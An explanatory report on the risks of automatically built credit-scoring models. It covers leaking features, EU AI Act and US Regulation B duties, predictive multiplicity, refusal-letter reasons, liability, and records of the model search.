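A data scientist at a travel company said their tool flagged a leaking feature only if its correlation with the target was about 99.99%. The data scientist prepared the table by hand to keep leaks out. Such a rule could easily miss the lender's "days in collections" column. Suppose 8% of borrowers default, their days in collections are spread evenly between 0 and 360, and everyone else has zero. The column identifies practically every default, yet its correlation with default is only about 0.86 because the number of days varies widely among defaulters. This is one person's description of one unnamed tool, and other tools may have better checks.

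Several users wanted more control over the search. One biomedical researcher found that AutoML kept producing complicated pipelines for a regression problem, so she restricted it to elastic nets, and the results improved. Others described turning experts' knowledge into the objective, because software can't work out from the data alone, for example, how much stock a supply chain should keep. But Xin and colleagues also heard from people who found the number of options overwhelming, so adding more controls doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them well.

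### Checks that users rely on

An engineer at a financial company told Sun and colleagues that her team compares AutoML's credit scores with those of an earlier model and investigates when they differ too much. This can catch a broken pipeline, but it can miss a change of features, such as the switch between verified and stated income in the earlier example. And if the old model relied on an unacceptable feature, a new model that also relied on it would produce similar scores and pass the check.

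Other users built a model by hand and compared it with the automatic one. This helps only if they compare how the models respond to changed inputs, not just their accuracy. Some XAutoML users wanted a filter by feature importance, which would address the issue more directly.

Privacy measures can also limit what a team can check. A machine learning researcher in retail told Sun and colleagues that his company hides information such as gender before his team receives the data. This stops a model from using gender directly, but the team can't test whether other inputs reveal it. Someone with access to both the model and the hidden column would have to run that test.

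Six of the 16 people Xin and colleagues interviewed went back to building models by hand for their most important projects, because they had to justify the design and the predictions. If other organisations do the same, fully automated models may be less common in the riskiest decisions than AutoML's popularity suggests. This is only partly reassuring, because the chest X-ray networks were designed by hand and still learned to read the letters.

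## Legal duties over the features a model uses

A lender may have to justify its model's features to a regulator, a court or a refused applicant. In 2026, the European Union postponed its main duties for AI in lending until December 2027, and the US federal credit regulator stopped treating a neutral feature's unequal effects as discrimination. US lenders must still keep protected characteristics out of their models, with a limited exception for age, and must tell refused applicants why they were refused. These rules also apply to features that software selected.

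### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

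Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds a credit model with AutoML and uses it is both.

| Duty | Requirement | What it means for an automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Examine where the data came from, whether they suit the purpose, and possible biases | Someone has to justify the candidate pool, including columns the software included by default |
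| Documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Describe the main design choices, what the system optimises and any third-party tools | Record the validation score, the search space and the AutoML package |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Tell deployers about the system's abilities, limits and accuracy | Find out where the chosen model fails |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people interpret the output and override it | Give staff more than a score |
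| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Check that the score reflects the conditions of use |

Article 10 covers validation and test data as well as training data, as VDE notes in *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026). Validation loans with "days in collections" already filled in therefore pose a problem, because they don't resemble new applications. The European Commission has told the bodies writing technical standards that "accuracy", which Article 15 requires, means a system's ability to do its task, and that the share of correct predictions is only one measure of it. A model that relies on the leaking column can't do its task, even if it scores well in validation.

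These articles don't list forbidden features. A provider could document its search thoroughly and still produce a model that relies on postcode. Other laws would determine whether that was discrimination.

The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help a lender test for proxies. The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

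EU data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation. In a February 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that someone subject to an automated credit assessment can ask how the company used their data. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. To do that, a lender has to change the inputs and rerun its model, much as in the audit described earlier.

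### Accuracy for individual applicants

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider should also consider how models with nearly equal accuracy treat each person. It bases this on Article 13 and Annex IV of the Act, which call for information about performance for "specific persons". It argues that if half of a set of equally accurate models would approve an applicant and half would refuse, none of those models can make a reliable decision about that applicant.

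They measure this disagreement with a conflict ratio. If $n_1(x)$ near-tied models predict one outcome for person $x$ and $n_0(x)$ predict the other, the ratio is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x),\, n_0(x)\}}{n_1(x) + n_0(x)}.$$

The ratio is 0.35 if 14 of 40 models refuse an applicant, zero if all the models agree, and 0.5 if they split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the ratio for every applicant, and that a person review cases with a high ratio. They acknowledge that this would go beyond deployers' current obligations.

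The calculation can be done with little computing power. On a data set about reoffending, 500 small decision trees included at least one dissenting model for 48% of people, compared with 52% for an exhaustive search with TreeFARMS, which found more than two million trees. Resampling the training data mattered more than the number of models. In an experiment on employment data, trees trained on the same 7,000 rows with different settings and seeds disagreed less than trees trained on resampled rows. An ordinary AutoML run trains most of its candidates on the same table, so it may understate the disagreement.

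The legal argument is less secure. Both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but Frohnapfel and colleagues omit "or groups of persons" when they quote them. A provider could argue that reporting accuracy for groups, such as applicants in each region, meets the requirement. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate". The conflict ratio is, as they acknowledge, one possible way to comply, and the Act doesn't clearly require it.

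Their tolerance is also very wide. In the employment experiment, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and models up to 10 percentage points less accurate counted as comparable. In the lender's table, where 8% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 92% accurate. That model would always fall within 10 points of the best one, so every refused applicant would have been approved by at least one comparable model. A lender would need a much tighter tolerance, or a measure that accounts for how rare defaults are.

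The conflict ratio also compares only predictions, so it is zero whenever the models agree. If every near-tied model relies on "days in collections", they may all approve a risky new applicant. The models may also all refuse someone, each because of a different feature.

### Protected characteristics in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

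The official commentary on Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. It allows no other protected characteristic as a variable. A lender would break this rule if its table contained sex or marital status and it used an AutoML package that includes every column by default. The code that Bui and colleagues collected from language models usually kept the sensitive columns, so a US lender that deployed it would often break the rule too.

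If the lender uses age, it could constrain the model so that predicted risk can't rise with age. This would protect elderly applicants from a direct penalty for age, but not from a penalty on a related column such as retirement. To keep using age, the lender also has to revalidate the system on its own data often enough to show that it still predicts well. The commentary suggests comparing default rates across score ranges or checking whether recent applicants differ from earlier ones. These checks might reveal a shortcut that stops working, but they would not reveal a proxy that stays accurate.

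### Neutral features with unequal effects

Postcode can be a proxy for a protected characteristic. Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. The CFPB's amendments then removed the test. A neutral feature now violates the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group.

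A lender that added postcode to a model to exclude members of an ethnic group would break the law. An AutoML search that keeps postcode because it lowers the error involves no such intention. The law is harder to apply when a lender learns from an audit that postcode stands in for ethnic origin, but keeps it because it predicts well. Knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it, but a refused applicant could cite the audit as evidence of intention.

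The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and to decades of regulation based on it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

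On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued to overturn the amendments, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before the amendments, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

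The amendments don't remove disparate-impact claims from other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed these claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court.

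Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending. The next year, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the 2024 text may not reflect a lender's current duties there.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. One was that its model for refinancing student loans put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the applicant's college as a feature. Another concerned a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

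Like the lender's default rate per postcode, the default rate per college makes an applicant's assessment depend partly on how others in a group repaid. But the allegations were about named inputs and a fixed rule, and the published case did not involve automated search. The case shows that a state may challenge a specific feature even when its values are accurate. The parties settled, so no court decided whether using the feature was unlawful.

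### Two truthful refusal letters

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must describe factors that the system actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how those factors relate to credit. The 2026 amendments left these requirements unchanged.

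The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, two equally accurate models add up each applicant's points and approve anyone with at least 60 points.

| Factor | Model 1: applicant | Model 1: average | Model 2: applicant | Model 2: average |
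|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Repayment history | 25 | 27 | 14 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 52 | 73 | 52 | 72 |

Both models refuse the applicant with 52 points. Under Model 1, the largest shortfall is 18 points for income, so the letter should give income as the main reason. Under Model 2, the largest shortfall is 16 points for repayment history. Woźnica and colleagues also describe how a refusal can be due to income under one model and to credit history under an equally accurate one.

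Each letter would be truthful for its own model, but the two would lead the applicant to do different things. Raising the applicant's income points to the average would bring the total to 70 under Model 1 but only 55 under Model 2. Improving the repayment history to the average would bring the total to 54 under Model 1 and 68 under Model 2. The applicant could follow the advice in one letter, apply again after the lender has rerun its search, and be refused again for a different reason.

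The lender has to take the reasons in the letter from the model that made the decision, even if the other model's reasons sound better, so it needs to record which version it used. If it averages the two models, the shortfalls are 10.5 points for income and 9 for repayment history, and the letter should give both. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to mention that another model would have given a different reason.

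Automatically generated features make the letter harder to write. If the main reason is the default rate in the applicant's postcode, writing "income" would be false, even if the two are correlated. For a feature such as income minus the postcode's average income, "income" leaves out part of the reason. In a stacked ensemble, reporting a low score from another model wouldn't explain the decision, so the lender has to trace the effect back to the original columns. A lender that can't explain a feature accurately has a practical reason to exclude it before the search begins.

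### Who answers for a feature nobody chose

US credit law makes lenders responsible for the features their scoring models use. A lender may buy a scoring system built on other lenders' data, but the commentary on Regulation B makes the buyer responsible for validating the system on the buyer's own data. If the system uses sex as a variable or produces false reasons for refusal, the lender can't excuse itself by blaming the vendor's software. It may be able to recover its costs from the vendor, depending on their contract.

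Under the EU AI Act, a vendor that sells a finished credit-scoring system under its own name is the provider, and a lender that only uses it is the deployer. The lender must use the system as intended and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. If the lender substantially modifies the system, it takes over the provider's duties. Rerunning the automated search on new columns could count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it in the original assessment.

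When a vendor supplies only an AutoML tool, the lender becomes the provider of any model it builds with that tool. The Act requires commercial suppliers of tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement generally doesn't apply to free, open-source tools, so a lender using AutoGluon has to rely on the tool's public documentation and code.

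These rules mostly match who could have prevented the problem.

| How the feature entered the model | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| "Days in collections" was in the exported table | Staff who set the candidate pool |
| The package computed a default rate per postcode | The lender, if the vendor documents this step and lets users turn it off |
| A modelling agent joined the collections ledger to the loan table | Whoever gave the agent access to the ledger |
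| A purchased model already used postcode | The vendor, though the lender could have tested for it |

Weerts and colleagues explain that an AutoML system needs at least a data set and an evaluation metric. The lender usually supplies both and can also test the result before using it, so it is reasonable to hold the lender responsible for most features of a model it builds. The case for holding the vendor responsible is stronger when customers can't change what the software does or, as in the retinal photograph study, can't see what it chose.

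Under the amended Regulation B, a lender can be fully responsible for its model without being liable for the effects of an unintended proxy.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

If several models predict about equally well, one may produce smaller differences between groups. *The legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms* (Black and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to look for such a model before deploying any model. The argument relies on disparate-impact law, so the 2026 amendments weaken it for federal credit regulation but leave it relevant to mortgages and to states with their own rules.

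The earlier fairness example shows why people might disagree about the result. The second model's error rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than the first's, but its gap in approval rates between groups was 5.2 points instead of 9.0. A supporter of the duty would say the second model meets the lender's needs almost as well and treats the groups more equally. The lender could reply that the second model would make about 40 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants, some of them costly defaults.

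The validation data might not settle the disagreement. With 2,000 validation loans, the difference in error is only eight loans, which could easily be luck. If the lender searched hundreds of models for a small gap, the chosen model's gap is probably smaller on the validation data than it will be on new applicants. *What constitutes a less discriminatory algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) concludes that a purely numerical definition won't work, partly because of this uncertainty, and that the legal standard has to depend on whether a company's search was reasonable.

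Some objections would remain even with perfect data. The CFPB worries that liability for unequal effects leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, which the law is meant to prevent. It also worries that lenders will avoid useful innovations because they can't predict the effects on each group. The Mortgage Bankers Association objects that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people and drop unnecessary restrictions.

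That incentive is weaker than it sounds, because a search that minimises error doesn't favour the model with the smaller gap when two models tie, and a lender that never compares the gaps won't know it had a choice. The objection about race-conscious choices is more serious, but it applies more strongly to setting different cut-offs by race, which treats individuals differently because of their race, than to removing postcode after finding that it adds little accuracy. Removing postcode applies the same model to everyone, even though the lender used information about groups to decide. The amended text of Regulation B doesn't directly address this kind of removal.

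Lenders may also lack the data for such a search. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask applicants for their race, so they have to estimate it from information such as names and addresses. Some lenders asked the CFPB to clarify whether they may use such estimates to check their compliance. Errors in the estimates make the measured gap between racial groups less reliable.

### Records of the search

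Whoever has to answer for a model needs to know how the search produced it. For the lender, a useful record would include:

- the source of each column, when its values become available, and who approved it
- the operations the software could use to create features, and the algorithms and settings it could try
- the validation score, the way the data were split, and any constraints
- the settings, scores and columns used for each near-tied candidate, with the reason for choosing the winner
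- the complete deployed model and the version that made each decision.

Existing law and supervisory guidance already cover part of this. The EU documentation duties apply to the data, design choices and tests, but don't clearly require a file on every rejected candidate. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to document their models and have them checked by people who hadn't built them. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors. Agencies can revise such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should follow its supervisor's current version. The guidance may not apply to lenders that aren't banks.

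Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest storing a small number of alternative models, so that a lender could calculate conflict ratios for new applicants and check whether those models would have given different reasons for a refusal. Storing only settings and scores takes up little space, but they may not be enough to rebuild a candidate model, because a search that stops after two hours can produce different models when repeated. Logs are especially useful when an agent wrote the code, since Luo and colleagues found that logs and code made faults in automated research easier to detect.

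Keeping full records also has drawbacks. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain copies of their training rows, so keeping hundreds of them means keeping more personal data. A small lender may not have staff to review the files. And where disparate-impact claims are still possible, a record showing that the lender rejected a model that performed almost as well and had a smaller gap between groups could help a plaintiff.

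This last drawback may discourage lenders from searching at all. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary self-tests, but only those that produce information the lender couldn't get from its existing loan files. An audit that reruns past applications through a model may therefore get no protection. One remedy would be to extend the protection to lenders that test their models and fix the problems they find, but refused applicants would then have less evidence to challenge a model with.
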